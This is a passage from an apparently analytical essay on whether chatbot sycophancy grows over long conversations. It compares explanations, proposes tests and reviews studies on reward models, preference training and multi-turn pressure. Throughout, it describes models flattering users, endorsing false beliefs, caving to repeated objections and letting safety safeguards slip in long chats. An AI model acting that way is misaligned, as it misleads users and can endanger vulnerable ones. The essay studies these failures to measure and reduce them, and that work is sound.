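But after a candid first reply, the probability that the second reply validates falls to 47%. The overall probability for the second reply is therefore 0.54 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.47, or 54%, the same as for the first. The same is true at every later turn. If a model predicts its own behaviour accurately and then acts on the prediction, some conversations move towards flattery and others towards candour, but the average rate of validation does not rise.

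Validation would rise on average only if something favored warm replies over candid ones. Users might argue with candid replies and accept warm ones, which would push the model toward warmth. They might also abandon chats that turn candid, leaving mostly warm conversations by turn 100. In that case, chat logs would show validation rising with length even if no model became warmer on average across a fixed set of conversations. Anyone measuring the slope in real logs should therefore compare early and late turns of the same conversations, rather than all turn-5 replies with all turn-100 replies.

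Models can drift without a human in the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. This supports the idea that a transcript can make a model drift, but it doesn't show whether the model was following its own earlier words or the copy's.

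### Length and the weakening of safeguards

OpenAI put forward an explanation based on conversation length. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly give the number of a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

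The admission is valuable because it came from a company that can see both the model's training and its users' conversations, but it is vague. OpenAI gave no failure rate or number of messages, didn't explain why the training degrades, and listed sycophancy separately as another area that needed improvement. A follow-up that October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This suggests developers could do something about whatever was degrading.

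A long conversation can make a model less safe in at least two ways. In one, the safeguards weaken as the text grows, perhaps because the model learned them mostly from short examples or because the instructions at the top make up an ever smaller part of what it reads. In the other, the safeguards are intact but the model fails to connect a harmless-looking message with a warning sign from much earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses the second problem. The company trained ChatGPT to use such signs and gave it short notes on safety-relevant context from a user's earlier conversations. In tests on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. Shortening the transcript would help with the first problem but would make it harder for the model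 to connect early signs with later ones.

This explanation doesn't fully account for rising validation. If everything a model learned in its second training faded as a conversation grew longer, the warmth it learned from approval training would fade too, and long conversations might become blunter. Validation would rise only if restraint faded more than warmth. That is plausible, because the first training may also support warmth, while the habit of gently contradicting an excited person may depend mostly on the second. But this is an additional assumption, and OpenAI's statements don't address it.

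The explanation also resembles route C, except that route C requires the reward model's errors to favour warmth. If longer conversations weaken safeguards in general, the model should also become less reliable in ways that don't please the user.

### A user who leads

A man who writes "I have an idea" at turn 1 may write "this overturns physics" at turn 40 because he has been up all night reading or is becoming manic, not because of anything the chatbot wrote. The chatbot might have answered the later message just as warmly in a fresh conversation. If so, its warmth doesn't depend on the earlier turns, and validation rises because the man's messages change.

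The best evidence for this rival explanation comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026). The paper recorded the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of three open models and found a direction that separates the ordinary helpful assistant from other characters, such as mystics and ghosts. It then used other AI systems to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four kinds of topic. The models stayed close to the ordinary assistant when the conversation was about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

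The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. If the effects of successive messages added up, the latest message should have predicted the movement better than the position. The paper concludes that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands to know what it is like to be an AI moved it away from that role.

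That evidence has limits. The simulated users were responding to the model's replies, so by turn 12 their messages already reflected what it had written, as the paper acknowledges. Pooling coding chats with therapy chats probably makes the latest message look more influential than it is, because a single message reveals which kind of conversation it belongs to. Distance from the ordinary assistant also isn't the same as validation, since a chatbot can flatter a business plan in an ordinary assistant's voice.

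This rival explanation can look identical to route B in a transcript, but here the user's claim would have grown even without the chatbot's earlier validation.

### Six tests

The table lists six tests and the result each explanation predicts in its pure form. In the second column, A, B and C are the routes described in the previous section. For the last rival, the table assumes that the model learned to match its user's enthusiasm during its initial training on ordinary text. If it learned this from approval training instead, that rival shares an important part of route B.

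| Test | Per-turn account | Constant sycophancy | Self-consistency | Weakened safeguards | User leads | Does only the per-turn account predict yes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same user message get more validation deeper in a conversation? | A and C: yes. B: no | No | Yes, after validating replies | Yes | No | No, shared |
| Does more approval training steepen the slope, with none in models that lack it? | Yes | No, it raises the level | No, if the opening replies are the same | No | No | Yes |
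| Does the reward model favour the more validating reply by a wider margin at later turns? | A and C: yes. B: only if claims grow | No | No | No, though its scores may get noisier | No | Yes |
| Do neutral replacements for the model's earlier replies remove the rise? | A: yes. B and C: no | There is no rise to remove | Yes | No | No | No, shared |
| Does conversation-level reward flatten the slope but leave the first reply alone? | A: it lowers both. B: it may steepen the slope. C: yes | There is no slope to flatten | Not through the longer horizon | Only through practice on long chats | No | No, unless both rewards use the same chats |
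| Is the rise confined to what raters reward? | Yes | There is no rise | No, earlier habits of every kind persist | No, unrelated safeguards slip too | No, it follows what the user wants | Yes, unless users are asking for praise |

Researchers can place the same message, such as "so you think I should quit my job and do this?", at turns 1, 10 and 50 of a conversation. If sycophancy is constant, the chatbot should validate the message equally each time. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this design, replaying real transcripts with more and more of the preceding messages restored.

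If validation does grow with a longer history, the growth could come from the added text, the model's own replies or the user's earlier messages, since all three increase together. A model that only follows its user may still respond to what the user wrote ten turns ago. A fairer comparison would hold the length constant and put the same final message after 50 turns with an excited user or 50 turns with a calm one.

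Route B predicts no growth in this test because its formula ties validation to the size of the current claim, which the researchers hold constant. A flat result would therefore count against routes A and C but not against route B, the most dangerous route in the per-turn account.

**The amount of approval training.** Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so they could give the same transcripts to copies with no approval training, a little and a lot. They would have to compare how steeply sycophancy rises over the conversation, because all the explanations are consistent with a higher overall level in the later copies. All the copies should also continue from identical opening replies. Otherwise a heavily trained copy will write a warmer first reply, self-consistency will carry that warmth forward, and the result will look like a rise that training produced directly.

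Companies usually add safety training alongside approval training, so either could explain why sycophancy rises over a conversation in a fully trained assistant but not in its untrained predecessor. The assistant's safeguards may weaken as the conversation gets longer, while the predecessor has none to lose. Separating the two explanations requires a model trained on approval without the safety data.

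Even a clean result would show only that approval training makes sycophancy rise over a long conversation, not that scoring one reply at a time is the reason.

Researchers could measure the reward model's margin without running the chatbot. They would write two answers to the same message, one more validating than the other, and have the reward model score both after a short conversation history and after a long one.

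Route A makes a definite prediction about the gap between the two scores. With the invented numbers used earlier (d = 1 and k = 0.1), take one reply that contains 2 units of validation and another that contains 1. If the previous reply contained w units, the more validating reply leads by

2w − 1.3

People would choose the warmer answer 21% of the time after a neutral reply (w = 0), 67% after a reply with one unit of validation, and 94% after a reply with two. The message and the two answers are the same in all three cases, so the shift comes from the warmth of the preceding reply. A long but cool conversation should therefore produce no such shift.

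In route C, a long, cool conversation can produce the shift because the reward model becomes worse at detecting when warmth is a mistake. With d = 1, the penalty on the warmer answer shrinks from 4 points to 1.3 as k falls from 1 to 0.1, even if the conversation gets no warmer.

None of the rival explanations works through the reward model's preferences, so none predicts a wider margin between the warmer and cooler replies. Reward models may score long texts erratically, but random errors would favour the cooler reply as often as the warmer one. This is therefore the most specific of the six tests. A wider margin would not by itself explain rising sycophancy, because the chat model could learn from it only if training included long enough conversations.

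**Neutral earlier replies.** Another test is to rewrite the model's side of the transcript in a neutral tone, keep the user's messages and run the next turn again. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did something similar with arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns, then edited the transcripts so that a chosen share of the models' earlier answers were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Inserting more errors lowered accuracy further, which is an effect of the models seeing what appeared to be their own mistakes. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this second effect. That doesn't establish whether reasoning would also stop a model from copying its own flattery, because tone, unlike a running total, has no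 right answer to check against.

In a test of validation, if the rise disappeared after the rewriting, that would count against weakened safeguards, route C and a user who leads, since the length and the user's messages are still there. It wouldn't separate self-consistency from route A, because in both, warm earlier replies make the next one warmer. Rewriting only the most recent reply might separate them. Route A's formula compares the next reply with the last one alone, so a single neutral reply at turn 29 should bring turn 30 most of the way back down, while a self-consistent model would still have 28 warm replies to imitate. The difference would be smaller if raters compare a reply with the tone of the whole conversation.

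Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with a placeholder, which works for requests about code. But in an emotional conversation, the user's next message may be "thank you, nobody has ever believed in me like that", and a model can infer the missing reply from it. Under route B, the rise should survive editing a recorded conversation because the user's claims have already grown, whereas in a live conversation with a neutral chatbot the claims should not grow.

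**Reward for the whole conversation.** The per-turn account is about the reward's horizon, so changing that horizon looks like the obvious test. Route A predicts that a longer horizon would greatly reduce, though not eliminate, the rise in sycophancy. It would also make the first reply less sycophantic, because a model that plans ahead limits validation from the start. With each later turn counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the same numbers as above, the first reply would contain 0.24 units of validation instead of 0.91, and turn 21 would contain about 1 unit instead of 8.65. The rise between the two turns would shrink by 90%, from 7.7 units to 0.8, and the first reply's validation would shrink by 74%.

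If no reply affects the score of any later one, rewarding the sum of the scores has the same effect as rewarding each reply separately. In the fixed-preference model from the previous section, the result would be 0.91 units at every turn under either kind of reward. Scoring the outcome, such as whether the user ended up with accurate beliefs, would reduce constant sycophancy equally in the first reply and the thirtieth. Under Route B, a score for the whole conversation could increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether it adds up the user's approval or reflects the user's later welfare.

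Training on whole conversations could also flatten the slope by giving the model practice at turn 60. This practice might repair weakened safeguards or teach the model not to imitate itself, whatever caused the original problem. The necessary control is a second model trained on the same long conversations but with a separate score for each reply. If both models improve equally, the short horizon was not the cause, and the problem probably came from a lack of long conversations in training, as in route C or the safeguards explanation. If only the model with conversation-level reward improves, which none of the four rivals predicts, then the horizon matters.

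The per-turn account predicts an increase in behaviour that wins approval, such as praise, agreement and affirmation of the user's self-image. Researchers can measure this alongside behaviour that few raters care about, such as whether the model still follows an instruction from the start of the chat to format dates a certain way. If length weakens safeguards and other training in general, the model should also follow such instructions less reliably. If self-consistency is the cause, the model should maintain whatever tone its early replies had, even a cold one, so a model that opened with harsh criticism should go on criticising.

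OpenAI's crisis-line example is hard to place in this scheme. The failed safeguard fits the weakened-safeguards explanation, but a chatbot that gives a user the dangerous answer he has been asking for is also giving in to him, and raters may often prefer replies that do what the user asks. Safeguards that block something users want are therefore a poor choice for this test. Users' wishes also make praise hard to interpret, because someone who fishes for compliments will get more of them from a model that merely follows. A better test would include users who ask to be contradicted. A model that merely follows should become more critical with them over time, while in route A praise should gradually return.

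### Telling route B from a user who leads

None of the six tests cleanly separates route B from a user whose claims were growing anyway, because five use recorded or scripted users and the other examines only the reward. Separating the two requires an experiment that randomly assigns real people. Half could discuss an idea with a warm chatbot for ten turns and half with a reserved one, and researchers could then compare how large their claims have become. The warm chatbot's group should make larger claims if validation emboldens people, but the groups should make equally large claims if the users' claims were growing anyway.

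Constant sycophancy could also produce a difference between the groups, since users would still learn from what the chatbot writes. Route B requires the chatbot to respond to larger claims with more validation, which researchers can test by sending a modest and a grandiose version of the same claim to separate new chats. The per-turn account also requires approval training to have strengthened that response. If a model without such training shows an equally large increase in validation for the grandiose version, then approval training did not create the loop between user and chatbot, though the loop may still be real and dangerous.

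Several of these causes may be at work in the same conversation. Approval training might make the first reply too warm, self-consistency might keep later replies warm, and a sleepless user might make the warmth grow. To estimate how much each side contributes, researchers could combine two of the edits described above. Each transcript would have either real or neutral replies from the model and either real or calm messages from the user, and all four versions would be cut to the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that validation at turn 50 is 2 points above its starting level when only the model's replies are real, 3 points above when only the user's messages are real, and 8 points above when both are. Then 3 of the 8 points appear only when a validating chatbot and an excited user are in the same transcript.

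## Does training on approval reward validation?

Approval training can make sycophancy grow over a conversation only if it rewards validation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that it does. The study used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using only these features predicted the crowdworkers' choices correctly 71% of the time on comparisons it had not seen, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

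Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply was preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature moved a reply's chance of being preferred more than about 6 percentage points from 50%, all else equal. In the same data, truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues then tested agreement against accuracy on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they did not hold the misconceptions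 themselves, their errors show how hard it is to spot a well-argued falsehood and don't measure how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

### When raters prefer agreement

Agreement is often the right response, and a preference for it is harmless when the user is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user is correct from cases where the user is not. A language model grader first classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or something else, then rated the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test replies, and all 24 of its errors were acceptable replies that it labelled inappropriate agreement.

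The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies from competing models; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
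|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

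The more agreeable reply won about 59% of non-tied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this advantage came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as on valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion poorly. Its largest gap in the table, 23.4 points, is for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, where a person describing a quarrel would most need to hear the other side. That gap may rest on as few as 100 comparisons, the paper's minimum for reporting a category. It also can't be attributed to agreement alone, because the two replies in an Arena vote usually come from different models and may differ in quality. But Arena voters are more like people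 who want a chatbot to approve of a personal decision, such as cutting off a sister, than paid annotators are.

If most user claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn from appropriate agreement to favor agreement in general, rather than only when the user is right. Whether this happens depends on how well the model can tell valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the comparisons but didn't train a model on them, so their audit doesn't settle the question.

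The preference for validating replies was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement, such as when they were defensive or treated the matter as settled. If users become more defensive as a conversation goes on, approval could favour validation more at turn 30 than at turn 1, even though raters never consider the turn number. The effect of higher stakes varied by dataset. In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims, but it fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. Route B requires approval to reward more validation for bigger claims, and these figures don't consistently support that, though higher stakes are only a rough stand-in for bigger claims.

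### How a small preference becomes a large habit

A preference that shifts a choice from 50% to 56% sounds too weak to produce a flatterer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into a much larger change in behaviour. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from the same ideal solution as Aouad and colleagues, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), with β as the penalty for divergence. Suppose that the user has stated a false belief and that every reply either endorses or corrects it. Their result can then be written as

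odds of endorsing after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing replies that the starting model would write, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting replies. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this penalty.) Training makes the model more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 56% of the time, roughly the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature. If all endorsements get one score and all corrections another, the difference between the scores is log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The trained model then endorses the belief 24% of the time with β at 1, 40% with β at 0.25, and 74% with β at 0.1. The raters' preference is the same in all three cases, but training amplifies it more when β is lower.

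The effect also depends on the starting model. With β at 0.1, a model that at first endorses the belief in 0.1% of replies ends up endorsing it in about 1.1%. This kind of training reweights replies the model already writes, so it has little effect on a belief the model almost never endorses. Differences between starting models may also help explain two contrasting results from Sharma and colleagues. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 made the model more likely to repeat users' mistakes, but when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from a different model, such mistakes became rarer. The same reward model can push two models in opposite directions because m₁ and m₀ are averages over the replies a particular model writes.

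Shapira and colleagues also identify the feature of the raters' choices that matters, which is the logarithm of the odds that raters pick an endorsement over a correction, averaged over pairs of the two. This is different from how often endorsements win. If the average is positive and the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, endorsements score higher on average and light training will increase sycophancy.

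Averaging the log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose that nine corrections in ten are dull and lose to an endorsement 60% of the time, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99% of the time. Endorsements win 54% of all comparisons. But the average of the log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so training would reduce sycophancy because the few excellent corrections outweigh the many mild preferences for endorsement. Under heavy training, a few endorsements with very high scores may likewise come to dominate, even if the average endorsement scores worse than the average correction.

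Shapira and colleagues took many factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each wrote 64 replies endorsing that answer and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made a model more sycophantic, and on the rest it made the model less so. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of questions, which fits the mixed results from Claude 2. These questions also all have known answers. In a conversation about a marriage or a theory of consciousness, raters have no known answer to check replies against, and the reward model may favour agreement more strongly.

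Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge, which has its own biases. In their second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a marking guide for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but in the guide for supportiveness, Claude instructed the judge to reward replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, some with guides that emphasised a value and others with guides that emphasised its opposite.

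After 1,000 training steps, models with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, against 36.9% for the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The difference between paired guides averaged 2.95 points and was almost 6 points for supportiveness. The average had been 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. Each test had a single message, so these results don't show whether sycophancy grows during a conversation. The researchers had picked these values because they tended to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding instruction can produce sycophancy, but it didn't measure how often developers write such instructions.

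### Sycophancy from data that barely contains any

If a model becomes more sycophantic after approval training, that doesn't prove that the people or systems choosing the replies rewarded sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case in which sycophancy increased without being rewarded.

One study tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have released its training data and intermediate versions. Each test began with a factual question that the model answered correctly. The user then objected without giving any argument, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

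OLMo 3's preference training used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. In about half of the pairs, the developers labelled the reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the reply from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, without anyone comparing the two replies. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection.

Blank and colleagues trained a model on this half of the data alone, and it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies counted as better. They repeated the training with 15 pairs of teacher models and found that the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 76% of the variation in the student model's sycophancy.

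Few of the replies were themselves sycophantic. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the pairs would have concluded that they discouraged sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the effect made no difference, and training on a random 75,000 pairs reproduced it in full.

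The likely explanation is that this method makes the student more like the preferred teacher in whatever ways the two teachers differ. A large model's replies differ from a small model's in thousands of slight ways, and the student seems to learn the tendency to give in along with them. Training the student only to imitate the preferred replies, with no rejected ones for contrast, produced less than half the increase. Six other methods that use contrasting pairs produced at least as large an increase as the original.

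This weakens a common argument for the first premise without refuting the premise. Preference training may make a model more sycophantic because raters like being agreed with, or because they like competent replies and the models that write those replies are more sycophantic in other situations. Removing every flattering reply from the data would eliminate only the first cause. Preference training also does not always increase sycophancy. Sycophancy fell slightly at that stage in another open model, Tülu 3, whose developers drew the replies from a wide range of models.

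Only about 4% of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, so Route C's assumption that training data contain few examples from deep in a conversation holds for this model.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-4o

The best-known case of approval making a commercial model more sycophantic is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published while the company was withdrawing the update, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". This explanation is close to the per-turn account, in which short horizons are also the problem, but OpenAI did not say the model became more flattering as a conversation went on.

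In a longer post on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This explanation supports the first premise for users' thumbs ratings, which seem to have favoured agreement, but counts against it for the main signal, which restrained agreement, whatever that signal consisted of. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

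OpenAI's checks before the release show how user approval can hide sycophancy. In small trials, real users seemed to like the new model. The standard automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

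Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the reply, as with thumbs ratings, because that person often shares the mistaken belief in the message. A user who presses thumbs-up at turn 20 has also read the previous 19 turns, so they may well have grown used to the conversation's tone, as route A requires, while a paid rater would not have. Route A would be more plausible if thumbs from long chats made up much of a company's reward. OpenAI has not published how the thumbs were distributed over turns.

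### Models that have already read chatbots

The first premise can be tested by measuring sycophancy before and after approval training, but the results have been mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that this stage increased only some kinds of sycophancy. By contrast, SYCON Bench, a test of how models respond to repeated pressure, found more sycophancy after alignment tuning. In comments on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025), readers argued over a 2022 Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 steps of training on human feedback changed a measure of sycophancy by less than 5%. Large models from Anthropic and Google had scored high on that measure before any such training, though OpenAI's had not. One side concluded that sycophancy comes mostly from ordinary human text, where people often talk to others who share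 their views.

The other side objected that a base model, one that has had only its first training, is no longer a clean starting point, because text collected since late 2023 contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing. If approval training made ChatGPT sycophantic, a later base model trained on many of its conversations may behave like ChatGPT and flatter the user when a prompt casts it as a chatbot. A researcher who compares that model before and after its own approval training may then find little change, even though approval training was the original cause of the sycophancy.

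Shapira and colleagues' formula also implies a ceiling effect. If training doubles the odds of endorsing a false belief, a base model that starts at 20% rises by 13 points, to 33%, while one that starts at 90% rises by less than 5 points, to just under 95%. Training has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but the smaller rise would look like weak evidence of its influence.

The objection is strongest against studies that find no change. It is weaker against studies that find a difference between two copies of the same model trained in different ways, such as those using the marking guides or the swapped labels in OLMo 3, because both copies were pretrained on the same text. It also doesn't apply to the oldest results. The 2022 experiment predates ChatGPT's influence on the web, and Claude 2's training text ended in early 2023, probably just early enough to avoid it. Those results remain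 good evidence that some sycophancy has a source other than approval. For newer models, a clean test would need a base model trained only on text written before ChatGPT.

Contamination also complicates the test that compares slopes in models with and without approval training. A recent base model has had no direct approval training, but its training data may include thousands of long chats in which an approval-trained assistant grew warmer, so it could reproduce the whole pattern.

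### What the model knows about its user

The text in a model's context can increase its agreement without any change in training. In their third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message in which an invented user made a doubtful claim, and varied the text before it. A one-paragraph profile of that user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

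The researchers also tested the models with long histories of about 32,000 tokens. Questions and answers about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Conversations full of personal detail raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when the details belonged to a different user. Something about personal conversation, rather than length alone, therefore made these models more agreeable, which counts against the simplest version of the weakened-safeguards explanation.

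A chat that begins with a coding problem and turns to the user's divorce gradually gives the model the kind of information that a profile provides all at once, so sycophancy could rise during the conversation. However, the histories were written in advance and each model wrote only the final reply, so the experiment can't show how a model and a user would influence each other over a conversation. The effects may also be smaller with real users, since the invented users expressed their preferences more clearly than most people do.

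### Does the preference grow with the turn number?

Almost all of this evidence is about the level of sycophancy. It supports a qualified version of the first premise: approval often favours validation slightly, hard training can greatly amplify that preference, and the result depends heavily on who is judging and what they are judging. The per-turn account, at least in routes A and C, also requires the more validating reply's advantage to grow over a conversation. No published study appears to have measured whether it does.

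The closest studies address other questions. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured endorsement slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user merely suggested a wrong answer in a single message. The challenge comes at a later turn but also applies more pressure, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 American adults discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, for three turns each, and then chose which one to continue with. That choice can show what people prefer after three turns, but not whether they would have chosen differently after one turn or thirty.

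A larger rise in sycophancy over a conversation after approval training also may not mean that raters favored validation more at later turns. A starting model might endorse a false belief 20% of the time at turn 1 and 30% at turn 30 because it copies its earlier replies. After training with the same 56% preference at every turn and β at 0.25, it would endorse the belief 40% of the time at turn 1 and 53% at turn 30. The rise would grow from 10 points to 13 even though the raters' preference stayed the same. To test whether approval training steepened the rise, researchers should compare odds, which in this example grow by the same factor over the conversation before and after training.

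Much of the data for a direct test already exists. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF chose between two replies at every turn, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues have graded 18,060 of those comparisons for agreement. Sorting them by turn number would show whether the 10.6-point gap changes from the first message to the last, though only for conversations as long as the crowdworkers had. The analysis would need to compare claims of similar validity from users who seem similarly open to disagreement, since both could change during a conversation.

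## Does validation rise from turn to turn?

Researchers have run thousands of long conversations between chatbots and simulated or scripted users, and in most of these experiments at least some chatbots did worse as the conversation went on. This supports the per-turn account less than it seems to, because the users' messages usually change too. The user presses harder, reveals more or makes a bigger claim, so a model with a fixed way of responding could produce the whole decline. None of the experiments shows a message getting more validation just because it comes later, although some come closer to testing this.

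### Users who insist that the model is wrong

In the simplest design, a user contradicts the model's answers. For TRUTH DECAY, Liu and colleagues gave three small models multiple-choice questions, followed by up to seven messages pushing a wrong answer. The user asked "Are you sure?", cited other people's opinions, or stated the wrong answer as fact. In the main version, the messages came from templates, so they didn't depend on what the model wrote. By the seventh follow-up, accuracy had fallen from 76.74% to 30.23% for Claude Haiku, from 49.30% to 26.76% for GPT-4o mini, and from 29.33% to 5.11% for Llama 3.1 8B.

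Llama's figures don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy compounds. Its accuracy was 29.33% after one follow-up, 6.00% after three and 5.11% after seven. Between the first and third follow-ups, the model lost more than half of its remaining correct answers each time, but after that it lost only about 4% each time. The answers that remained correct may have been the ones the model gave most reliably. The paper reports that Claude's initially correct answers changed at a fairly stable rate of about 10% per follow-up. If none of them changed back, only 48% would remain correct after seven follow-ups, even though the model never became easier to sway.

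The same arithmetic applies to any test that counts how many conversations have gone wrong so far. If a model has a fixed chance p of giving way at each turn and never recovers, the share of conversations in which it has given way by turn n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that the model validates the user at a given turn, is 10% and independent of earlier turns, the chance of at least one validation is 41% by turn 5, 65% by turn 10 and 93% by turn 25. This cumulative chance rises steeply even though the model's behaviour at each turn is constant.

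Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, report a curve of this kind. A language model played a user who firmly believed something false. It read each reply from the target model, then chose its next argument from a menu of 24 tactics. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the target stated the false belief as a general truth. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had stated the false belief in 25% of conversations by turn 5 and 65% by turn 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 51% and 97%.

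These totals can only rise. A better measure of slope is the chance that a model which has held out so far gives way in the next five turns, which can be worked out from the published totals:

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
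| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |

For all four models, the chance of giving way was lower after turn 10 than before it, though the last figures for Gemini rest on only a few conversations. This is evidence against a steep rise in every conversation, but a rise is still possible. The models probably gave way first on the questions where they were least firm, leaving those where they were firmest. This sorting could hide a growing tendency to give way within each conversation.

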